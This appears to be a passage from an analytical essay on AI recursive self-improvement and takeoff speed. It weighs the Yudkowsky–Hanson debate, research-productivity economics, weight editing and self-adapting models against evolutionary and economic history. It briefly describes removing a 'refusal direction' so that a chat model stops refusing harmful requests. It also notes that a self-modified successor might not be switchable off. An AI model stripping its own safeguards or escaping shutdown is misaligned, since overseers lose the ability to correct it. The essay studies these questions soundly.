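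Yudkowsky answered that the tools had left the hardest part of the work untouched. A word processor makes it easier to rearrange sentences but not to think of better arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is dealing with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent shrinks to 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also depended on the rest of the world for most of its technology. If a group makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote in *Recursion, Magic* that things might have gone differently if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

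Yudkowsky had put the advantage from a computer at about 10 per cent, and Hanson asked whether he believed that modern office workers were so little ahead of those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only gains that people could use to make better tools. Those are the right gains to count, but his percentages were illustrations, and neither man measured how much faster Engelbart's team built tools as its tools improved.

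The history fits both explanations. The team was small, it changed nobody's brain, and it ran out of money. The explanations have different implications for a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work itself. Yudkowsky's account implies that the main obstacle would be gone, while Hanson's implies that the system would still need the many small discoveries made by people outside it.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

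Economists have looked for a broader pattern than Engelbart's single case by comparing how much research people do with how fast technology improves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity is falling sharply wherever they looked. In the working-paper version (2017), they measure research productivity by dividing a technology's annual growth rate by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. If research productivity were constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

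Moore's law is the best-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. The estimated fall depends on whose research spending is counted, ranging from a factor of 8 on the most conservative measure to 352 on one that covers only Intel and AMD.

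| Technology | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on crop protection, research productivity rose slightly for cotton but fell for the other three crops they studied. Across the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 or 14 years just to keep growth steady.

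Duplicated work could explain some of the decline. If doubling the number of researchers produced only 68 per cent more ideas, the 18-fold decline for chips would shrink to about ninefold, which is still large.

The choice of unit matters more. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage gains as equal amounts of progress, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. From 1971 to 2014, chip density rose about three-million-fold, and the average researcher's output, measured by the number of transistors added to a chip each year, rose more than 150,000-fold. Each further doubling took more researchers because the problem had become harder, not because they had become worse at their jobs.

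All these figures reflect both the difficulty of the problems and the quality of the tools, without separating them. If better software and instruments made each chip researcher ten times as effective between 1971 and 2014, the next doubling must have become 180 times as hard. The data are therefore compatible with large improvements in scientific method, but they show that such improvements were not enough to maintain exponential growth without many more people.

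Recent work disputes the broader conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that US firms now obtain more patents from the same amount of research. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in labour productivity has stayed fairly steady over four decades, but growth has declined after accounting for patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, adding researchers, human or artificial, may do less for economic growth than the earlier work implies, a possibility that EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises.

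A patent is a legal claim, though, and firms can file more of them without having better ideas. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research (2026)* lists at least five measures of research productivity and warns that they do not move together. Difficulty in selling ideas also doesn't explain the chip results well, because they are based on transistor counts rather than sales. Chip designers used computers to design better computers, which is the kind of feedback Engelbart wanted, but their industry still needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep up the same pace.

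## What could an AI change in itself that mutation and human learning cannot?

Chip designers cannot rewire their own brains, whereas every part of an AI is stored on or built into computers that people already know how to modify. But an AI's abilities are not written out line by line in its code. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published about 700 lines of code that run Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The code specifies which numbers to multiply and add, and contains nothing about French or chemistry. The model's knowledge of those subjects is in its weights, of which the smallest version has about 7 billion.

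"Its own code" can refer to several parts of a current AI. One is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model.

| Part | How people change it | Time for one change | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Edit text and ordinary code | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Weights | Train the model further, or occasionally edit the numbers | Hours to months | They can read the numbers, but mostly can't tell what they do |
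| Training code and data | Edit the code, collect or filter examples | Hours to edit, then up to months to train a model with the result | The code, yes, but there is too much data |
| Hardware | Rent more chips, or design new ones | Days to rent, usually years to design | Yes, with specialist tools |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improving systems by whether they update the weights or the scaffold. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, but weight changes are more stable. Most AI systems don't update their weights during use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional practice as training a model and then freezing it, and also reviews methods that adjust some or all of the weights during use.

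Nobody can say exactly how much of a system's ability lies in each part, because the parts work together, but researchers can keep the weights fixed and change the scaffold. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on real software faults. It fixed 1.3 per cent of them with a simple scaffold that gave it some relevant files and asked for a correction, and 12.5 per cent with one that let it search, edit and run the code. A scaffold can evidently bring out a lot of ability, but it would not help a model that could not program.

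Training code and data affect an AI through the weights they produce. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on over 15 trillion word fragments. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read that much text. The training took about 31 million chip-hours, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for eleven weeks.

Hardware limits how large a model can be and how many experiments its developers can run, although it contains no skills itself. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, guessed that specialised chips could bring a 100- to 1,000-fold gain but would take at least a month to manufacture. His estimate predates today's language models, and AI companies have since achieved some of that gain.

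### Gradient descent

Programmers write the training code but don't choose the weights. A procedure called gradient descent finds them. A language model predicts the next word fragment in a text, and a formula, the loss, measures how wrong it was. The computer then calculates the slope for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

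new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The computer repeats this with new text many thousands of times.

Gradient descent is itself an optimisation process, because it reliably finds settings that chance would almost never produce. It uses much better information than natural selection does about which changes will help. In a network with n weights, a small random change typically alters the loss by only about 1/√n as much as a gradient step of the same size, and half the time it increases the loss. For 27 billion weights, that fraction is about 1/164,000. Natural selection has no such gradient to use, because nothing in a cell calculates how each DNA letter affects the number of its descendants.

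Like selection, gradient descent has no foresight. It follows the local slope, so it can miss a better design if the way there leads through worse ones. It also does not change its protected level, which consists of the loss, the update formula and the layout of the network, all set by the programmers.

Turchin remarks that for a neural network, learning and changing its program are similar. But by the standard Yudkowsky applied to the brain, an AI that trains itself on more text is only learning more, while one that alters its training code is changing how it learns.

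### The claimed advantages

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists advantages that a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself, might have over humans. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) expands on them. Engineers who build AI already have some of these advantages, so it matters whether each one would be new or only pass from the engineers to the AI.

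**An AI could make planned changes to many parts of itself at once.** Yudkowsky writes that "evolution never refactors its code", meaning that it doesn't reorganise a design that works. His example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter DNA sequences called codons stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A cell could use a spare codon for a new amino acid and make new kinds of protein. But changing what a codon means alters every protein whose gene contains it, which would kill a complex organism unless all those genes changed at the same time.

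A few lineages have reassigned codons, so "never" is a little too strong. Human mitochondria, whose own genome has just 13 protein-coding genes, read one of the usual stop signals as an amino acid. Biologists can reassign codons on a much larger scale. In 2019 Julius Fredens, Jason Chin and colleagues reported a strain of *E. coli* in which they had replaced 18,214 codons, and Chin's laboratory later gave the freed codons new meanings. Scientists therefore have this advantage for the things they design, but not for their own brains. Software engineers have it for code, but they can't choose billions of weights by hand, so they use gradient descent.

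Natural selection needs intermediates that can survive. An AI that edited a copy of itself could pass through designs that don't work yet, just as an engineer can leave a copy of a program broken for weeks while the original runs. Turchin points out that an AI rewriting its own core while running could crash. If it starts a modified copy instead, it may not be able to switch that successor off.

**Inspecting the mechanism.** Yudkowsky notes that people can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. He also suggested that an AI might have a sense for code, like our sense of sight. Sotala describes a sense that would recognise two differently written programs as the same calculation, much as we see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. AI engineers can already record every value inside a neural network as it runs, which no neuroscientist can do with a living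 brain. But the engineers usually can't say what most of the values mean.

An AI could test changes on copies of itself and return to an earlier version if they fail. Sotala imagines a digital mind making thousands or even millions of modified copies, testing them at length and deleting those with harmful or useless changes. Evolution also copies and tests, but it can't return to a version that has died out. Lenski could restart his bacteria from an earlier generation only because he had frozen samples. Scientists can go back to an old theory, but they can't copy a colleague, and a replacement takes decades to raise and educate.

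A model with 27 billion two-byte weights takes up 54 gigabytes. A fast network connection can copy it in under a minute, while a person speaking at 39 bits per second would need about 350 years to read it out. AI laboratories routinely save a model's weights during training and return to an earlier save when something goes wrong. Copying and restoring versions helps an AI improve itself only if it has tests that distinguish better versions from worse ones.

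**Running many versions in parallel.** Evolution does this on an enormous scale. Science has many researchers, but each of them has to learn the field separately. An AI could run as many copies as its hardware allowed, although they would share one another's blind spots. Parallel work also has a limit, which Sotala illustrates with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a task can be divided among n workers, the task goes faster by a factor of

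1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90 per cent of a research project can be divided among copies of an AI, a thousand copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast. But extra copies could take on a larger project in the same time.

An AI could replace its own learning rule, which no scientist can do to their own brain. AI engineers already make this change to AI systems regularly. For example, after 2014 they widely adopted Adam, a rule that gives each weight its own step size based on that weight's recent slopes.

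| Advantage | Natural selection | Scientists | Engineers building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned changes to many parts | No | In what they design, not in their brains | In code, but not weight by weight |
| Passing through broken designs | Only if the intermediates survive | In what they design | Yes |
| Inspecting the mechanism | No | Only a small part of the brain | Every number, but few of the meanings |
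| Copying, testing and rolling back | Copies and tests, but can't roll back | Records and inventions, not people | Yes |
| Many versions in parallel | Yes | Many people, each trained separately | Yes, as far as hardware allows |
| Replacing the learning rule | Slowly, through the evolution of brains | No | Yes |

The engineers already have a version of every advantage on the list, so a self-modifying AI could make few kinds of edit that they can't. The difference is that its edits would also improve the system making them.

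### One new learning rule in mice, people and machines

The brain's rule for strengthening connections depends partly on the NMDA receptor, a protein that detects when two neurons are active together. Young mammals have more of a version that stays open longer than adults do. Suppose a mutation makes a mouse keep producing this version as an adult, and that this helps it learn.

Under natural selection, the mouse must first survive with the new rule and any side effects. If the mutation gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage and isn't lost by chance, it then takes about 1,400 generations to spread from one in a million to half the population. For humans, at 25 years per generation, that would be around 35,000 years. Each animal also has to learn everything from the beginning, because a new rule brings no memories with it.

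In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues made this change deliberately. They gave mice extra copies of the gene for the youthful version, and the mice did better on several tests of learning and memory. The scientists could choose the gene and didn't have to wait for a mutation to spread, but they still had to breed the mice and let them grow up. The experiment also left the scientists' own brains unchanged. Even if someone thought it ethical to try this on human embryos, it would take about twenty years to find out whether the children became better scientists.

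A neural network's learning rule is a few lines of training code. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues reported a search for a better rule. Starting from a variant of Adam, a computer made random edits to copies of the rule, trained small networks with each version, and kept the best versions to edit further. The researchers then tried the most promising rules on larger tasks and simplified the winner, which they called Lion. It cut the computation needed for training by up to a factor of five in some image-recognition work, with smaller gains for language models.

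Lion came from mutation and selection, the same basic method evolution uses. The search was faster because the computer edited a short program that it could test on small networks, and a bad variant wasted only a little computing time.

Lion didn't improve any network that researchers had already trained. Likewise, if a language model discovered a better training rule, there would be no cleverer model until someone used the rule to train it further or to train a successor. The generation time (the time one turn of the improvement loop takes) would then include that training, which can take months for a large model. Further training would keep most of what the model had already learned, whereas under evolution each brain starts afresh.

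### Weights that nobody can read

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was about an AI that fully understood its own code and could redesign all of it. Sotala likewise said that a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. He expected this to be easier for an AI than for a human mind copied into a computer, because the AI's designers could make it easy to understand and give it their design documents.

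In this respect, today's language models resemble the copied mind more than the documented AI. Their designers can describe how training works and how the layers fit together, but most of the abilities are stored in weights that gradient descent found and that neither people nor the model can read as a program. To become better at chemistry, a model has to change the training and produce a successor, as human engineers do, because it can't look up its chemistry routine and correct it. The legibility objection is that "redesigning itself" then mostly means ordinary AI development, with the same uncertain experiments and long training runs.

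Yudkowsky anticipated part of the problem in 2002, when he wrote that the weaker an AI is, the smaller the parts of itself that it can understand. At first it would have to work on small components with clear measures of success supplied by its programmers, who would account for nearly all the progress. But he was imagining an AI whose parts had been designed for a purpose. Gradient descent doesn't label the parts of a network, and even a very capable model might find them hard to separate.

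One reply is that an AI doesn't need to read its weights, because the training code is readable and very important. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. The benchmark didn't involve neural networks, but it shows how much performance can depend on readable code. An AI could also work on such code faster than people can, with many copies working at once. Ren and colleagues add that earlier self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, while language models can propose changes in ordinary language, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search.

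If this reply is right, self-improvement would look like AI research. It would mostly be faster, unless the AI's successors were also better at research, and training runs would still take time. But unreadable weights would be much less of an obstacle, since human engineers have improved AI a great deal without being able to read them.

Another reply is that people may learn to read the numbers inside a network. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do, and have had some success. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction, a pattern in the values that pass between its layers. When they edited the weights to remove that pattern, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. The edit was precise and required no training, but switching off a behaviour is much easier than adding a new ability.

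### Attempts to edit weights directly

Researchers have mostly used direct editing to change facts that a model has learned. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that could alter a language model's weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such editing is appealing because it can correct an outdated fact without retraining the model.

Knowledge editing has had disappointing results. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the criticism, including a finding that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edits that only appear to work. An edited model gave the new answer to a plain question, but reverted to the old one when the prompt also asked whether Joe Biden was the US president.

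Damage from edits also accumulates. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) tested two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and found that editing thousands of facts at once severely harmed a model's mathematics and language skills. Its own method reportedly preserved nearly all of those skills after 10,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) still found that carefully targeted edits systematically weaken a model's core abilities, especially when made one after another, though it doesn't reject the approach. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) still called edited models' ability to apply a new fact in other contexts "far from satisfactory", but suggested that the usual approach to editing might be partly to blame.

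If changing one fact is this difficult, a model is unlikely to redesign its own reasoning by hand any time soon. But facts may be especially hard to change, because a network can store the same fact in several places and connect it to many others.

### Models that write their own training

A model can also choose what to train on and let gradient descent update its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes down what follows from it, and gradient descent trains the model on these notes. The outer loop tests the updated model without showing it the passage and rewards it for notes that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful training material.

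After training on the passages alone, the model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly. With notes it wrote itself after practice in the outer loop, it reached 47 per cent, a better result than with notes from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a small model solved visual puzzles by choosing from a menu of data transformations and training settings. Its choices succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts, up from 20 per cent before practice, but a training recipe designed by people did better. The test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues chose because they knew suitable training could solve them.

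SEAL teaches a model to write better training material for itself, but the way the model learns stays largely the same. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code. In practice, both SEAL and the paper's own experiments let the model choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then turns into new weights.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a tool for running Python code. The model could examine its internal values and test edits on practice problems, but the software blocked any training, including gradient descent. The model's main failing was that it often didn't finish its answers. In one session, 80.5 per cent of its practice answers reached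 the length limit, while 96 per cent of those it completed were correct.

The model compared its internal values for finished and unfinished answers and found a direction that separated them. Its first edits made things worse, but it then weakened the direction by 5 per cent in one early layer, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions, in which the software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In five of them, the model chose not to submit an edit. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8 per cent, largely because the model finished more answers within the limit. The edit changed a setting that affects how quickly certain layers forget earlier text, increasing it by 0.5 throughout the network. This probably taught the model no new mathematics, and a human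 engineer could have tried it. But the model found the edit by experimenting on itself for a few hours on a single chip.

Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, although each smaller model had only one session on its own weights.

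The 27-billion-weight model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with strong noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The intact model found the faulty table and limited its extreme values, which raised accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent before the damage. The fault was unusually easy to spot because one weight was 1,397 times the typical size in its table. The model had also edited 19 healthy tables, and when the researchers kept only its change to the faulty one, accuracy rose to 55 per cent.

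Every session began with the original weights, so an improved model never edited itself. The edits were self-modification, but the experiment did not test whether they made the model better at finding further improvements.

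## Do past jumps in evolution and technology show that changes to the optimiser matter most?

No AI could usefully edit itself in 2008, so Yudkowsky and Hanson argued mostly from history. If Yudkowsky was right, progress should have sped up most when the optimiser changed, and less when an unchanged optimiser made a discovery.

Hanson's *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008) examines whether changes to the optimiser mattered most in past jumps. Hanson read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations in three tiers. New optimisers rank highest, and these are natural selection, human brains with culture, and perhaps one day an AI that can redesign itself. Improvements to an existing optimiser, such as cells, sex, writing and science, rank second. Object-level discoveries that lead to others rank third. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky offered no theoretical argument for this order, but thought history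 could test it.

### The fossil record

Hanson's source listed five main events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction perhaps 1.1 billion and animals 0.6 billion. Cells and sex belong to the second tier of the ranking, and none belongs to the first. The beginning of human culture is far less noticeable in the fossils. Hanson concluded only that the record "doesn't strongly support" the ranking.

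Some readers objected that humans are very noticeable. Many of North America's large mammals disappeared around the time people arrived, and nobody has found pottery from before there were humans. A more serious problem is that fossils can hardly show either top-tier event, so the test provides little evidence either way. Natural selection must have begun by the time of the first cells, and too little rock survives from before then to show what changed. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, so culture has existed for less than a thousandth of the period on Hanson's list.

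### Three growth jumps

We have better data on more recent history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years. For most of that period, the estimates are based on population, since nobody recorded output. Hanson finds long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, separated by jumps in the growth rate. The table shows his preferred model, from a 2000 revision of the paper.

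| Mode | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Largest brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | World output | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | About 140-fold |

On Yudkowsky's account, the jump to hunting should be by far the largest, because it marks the arrival of humans, and farmers and factory workers had much the same brains as hunters. But Hanson found that the jumps to hunting, farming and industry were similar in size.

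At the first jump, though, the curve switches from the brain size of animals to the output of humans, and Hanson acknowledges that these aren't directly comparable. A curve that counted manufactured tools might show a far bigger jump, since other animals make so few.

The hunting figure also depends on only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built his own growth model, doubted that sophisticated mathematics could get much more out of such data than verbal argument could.

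Even the estimate of the industrial jump depends on the model. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponential curves, which matches the data almost as well. In that model, the shift to industry speeds up growth in two steps, first 15-fold and then fourfold. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article, he used a doubling time of 15 years for the industrial economy, which makes the jump about 60-fold, compared with 250-fold for farming.

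His preferred model puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, which implies that output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by then. But in the late 2010s the world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year, a doubling time of about 23 years.

The jumps at farming and industry were still very large, and neither required a new kind of brain. That is the best evidence in Hanson's test, if output is a good measure of optimisation. He defends population as a measure because, for most of history, better techniques led to more people rather than richer ones. But a population can also grow by moving to an empty continent with the same tools.

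In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky suggested measuring the amount of complex order created per unit of time instead. He expected a graph of it to have two great breaks, at the beginning of life and at the arrival of human intelligence, which designs complex machinery far faster than natural selection can. But nobody can draw this graph, because we don't know how to count complex order. Each man's choice of measure largely determines which events look important.

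Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether the events belong in one category. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that anyone who groups human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together has almost reached Hanson's conclusion already. Hanson replied that his categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades. He considered Yudkowsky's theory new and untested.

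Yudkowsky later cited the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. For example, the United States had seen a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, all the growth since the first farmers came from brains that nobody could redesign, so past growth rates may be a poor guide to growth once researchers can redesign their own minds. This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's extrapolation, but it doesn't tell us what the new growth rate would be.

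### Writing and farming, science and industry

Hanson also questioned the causes that Yudkowsky's account seemed to require. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farming. Hanson thought it more plausible that farming led to writing, and that people settled down once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place.

The dates support him more strongly than he claimed. People in the Middle East were farming several thousand years before anyone there wrote, and farming also began independently in New Guinea, which had no writing, so writing cannot have caused farming.

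Science is a harder case. Hanson argued that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guessed that industry instead grew out of networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy. As weak evidence, he noted that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Journals were therefore already growing about as fast as the whole economy later did.

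If Hanson is right about the networks, the main cause of industry was still a change in how people search. Specialists who publish their results and check one another's work find more than they would separately. His explanation contradicts Yudkowsky's emphasis on scientific thinking but is compatible with the broader idea that changes to the optimiser matter a great deal. Hanson accepted that such changes are probably stronger, all else equal, but he thought the link was much weaker than Yudkowsky did.

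### Power without wisdom

Hanson's remaining objection, which doesn't depend on growth data, is that a system may be able to change its whole meta level without having "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". When Fan and colleagues gave small language models access to their own weights, two of the models broke themselves by adding random noise.

Hanson therefore suspected that inventing an AI that can edit itself might not be among the most dramatic transitions. On his account of farming, people had to build up a lot of practical knowledge before they could live in one place. Self-editing AI could develop the same way, with little change in growth until someone learns which edits help.

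Yudkowsky agreed that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code. They disagreed about how quickly an AI could learn to use that access, and whether it could do so without help from the rest of the world.

### Chimpanzees and the spread of ideas

Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating from earlier life would have led people to underestimate human brains. In his post *Surprised by Brains*, two imaginary observers argue about the first humans. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like that. The Skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with these hominids, so chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas.

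When a reader challenged this as a surface analogy, Yudkowsky admitted that it was one and that it proved nothing. He wanted to show that a true prediction can sound absurd in advance. False predictions can sound absurd too, so the story gives no reason to think rapid self-improvement more likely.

Hanson drew a different lesson from the chimpanzees. They could not catch up with humans because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, whereas people copy one another's inventions, which limits the lead of whoever invents something first. He asked what would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved way of thinking in their brains. That explains why humans might fall behind, but other AIs might be able to use the same improvements. Hanson went on to ask why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread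 to the others.

### The hominid argument

Even a system that can improve its own improver will soon stall if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky's main evidence against such a stall comes from the evolution of humans and their extinct relatives. He uses rough intervals of 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If selection was constant and the second step needed ten times as much selection as the first, the second interval should have lasted about 32 million years.

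This assumes that the two steps were of similar size. Brain volume provides a rough check. It was about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, 900 in *Homo erectus* and 1,350 in modern humans. Each step added about 450 cubic centimetres, which was a 100 per cent increase in the first step and a 50 per cent increase in the second. Growth sped up in cubic centimetres per million years and held steady in percentage terms, at roughly 25 per cent per million years.

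However, brain volume is a crude measure of intelligence. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but their tools changed much more slowly than ours have. Yudkowsky also mentions tools, campfires and the anatomy of the throat, but gives no measure that would make them comparable steps.

The argument also depends on selection for intelligence not having increased much. But hominids may have increasingly competed through intelligence. If selection for it rose a thousandfold, the second interval could have involved much more selection despite being short.

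Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure almost certainly rose, but he argues that the benefit of each mutation can't have fallen far. By the standard formulas, a new mutation with a fitness advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, it would take about 87,500 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is over two million years, longer than the time from *Homo erectus* to us.

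These formulas describe one new mutation spreading on its own, but intelligence depends on many genes. Geneticists have linked thousands of variants to how long people stay in education, nearly all with tiny effects. Selection can raise the average of such a trait by making many variants slightly more common, without any of them having to spread to the whole population. The benefit of each variant could therefore have fallen further than Yudkowsky allows.

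The formulas also measure success in leaving descendants, which can differ from gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that hominids may have preferred mates who seemed slightly cleverer. If so, a small mental advantage could have led to many more children, a benefit that an AI redesigning itself would not get.

Human history may be a biased sample, since nobody would be around to study a planet where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky compares the evolution of intelligence to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if some locks are ten times harder than others. Likewise, any very improbable steps towards intelligence should be spread out over the history of life. Hominid evolution took only a few million years, which is too short for one of those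 steps, so on this view it was probably about as easy as it looks.

What was easy for natural selection may not be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find most things easier, because they can plan. Evolution has produced very few freely rotating wheels, for example, because half a wheel is rarely useful. But if engineers found the early steps much easier than evolution did and the last ones only slightly easier, their progress could still slow as they approached human intelligence. Yudkowsky would be astonished by this, because humans share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees. His view is still a guess about how difficult engineering will be, which we cannot measure from hominid fossils.

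### Christiano on what evolution selected for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the jump from chimpanzees to humans tells us little about deliberate design. He argues in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* (quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*) that evolution did not select chimpanzees mainly for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Evolution might therefore have left out simple changes that would have made them much better at these things. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects them to find such gains along the way and make smoother progress.

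If he is right, the hominid argument is also somewhat weaker, because we can't infer how much selection it takes to produce a good scientist from how long other abilities took to evolve.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the question in a written debate. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear power plants either, yet brains that had evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people could build them. A small change to an ape's brain can evidently make a vast range of new tasks possible, and Yudkowsky thought AI developers might come across a similar change. In his view, Christiano had shown that the circumstances were different but had only assumed that progress would be smooth.

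Much depends on whether developers are likely to overlook simple, powerful changes, as a commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observed. They sometimes do. In 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for a version of the model and raised its score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Anyone could copy the trick once the result was public, so the sudden gain didn't give one laboratory a lasting lead.

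### Pope on culture

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributed the sudden jump in human abilities to culture. He was arguing against the prediction that AI abilities will leap ahead in the same way. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass on much more of what they learned, so later generations could build on it.

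Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the gene pool only once. Even if just one ten-thousandth of what people learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The figure is very rough, because it treats one update in a brain as worth at least as much as a whole generation of selection.

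Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers get the most from their computation by training one large model rather than millions of tiny ones. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the last, so reusing the old computation would not produce a leap as large as the one humans made.

Jan Kulveit disputed the biology in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals already had ways to pass on more than their genes: young animals copy their parents, and beavers can inherit a dam. Kulveit asked why evolution had left such a large gain unused if passing on knowledge was so valuable and the means already existed. He suggested that culture might have become a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread and changed across many brains and led to fire, language and trade. He offered this only as a possible cause,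 and argued that nobody understands the human jump well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

Kulveit also pointed out that GPT-4 lost what a user had taught it as soon as the user opened a new chat. Scaffolds can now save notes between sessions, but most AI systems still don't update their weights during use. So some of what each copy works out is still lost, much as it was for Pope's animals.

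On either account, culture changed how people search while their brains stayed largely the same. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that changes to the optimiser can matter enormously, but it also means that a very large jump happened without anyone rewriting the brain, the part he considered most important.

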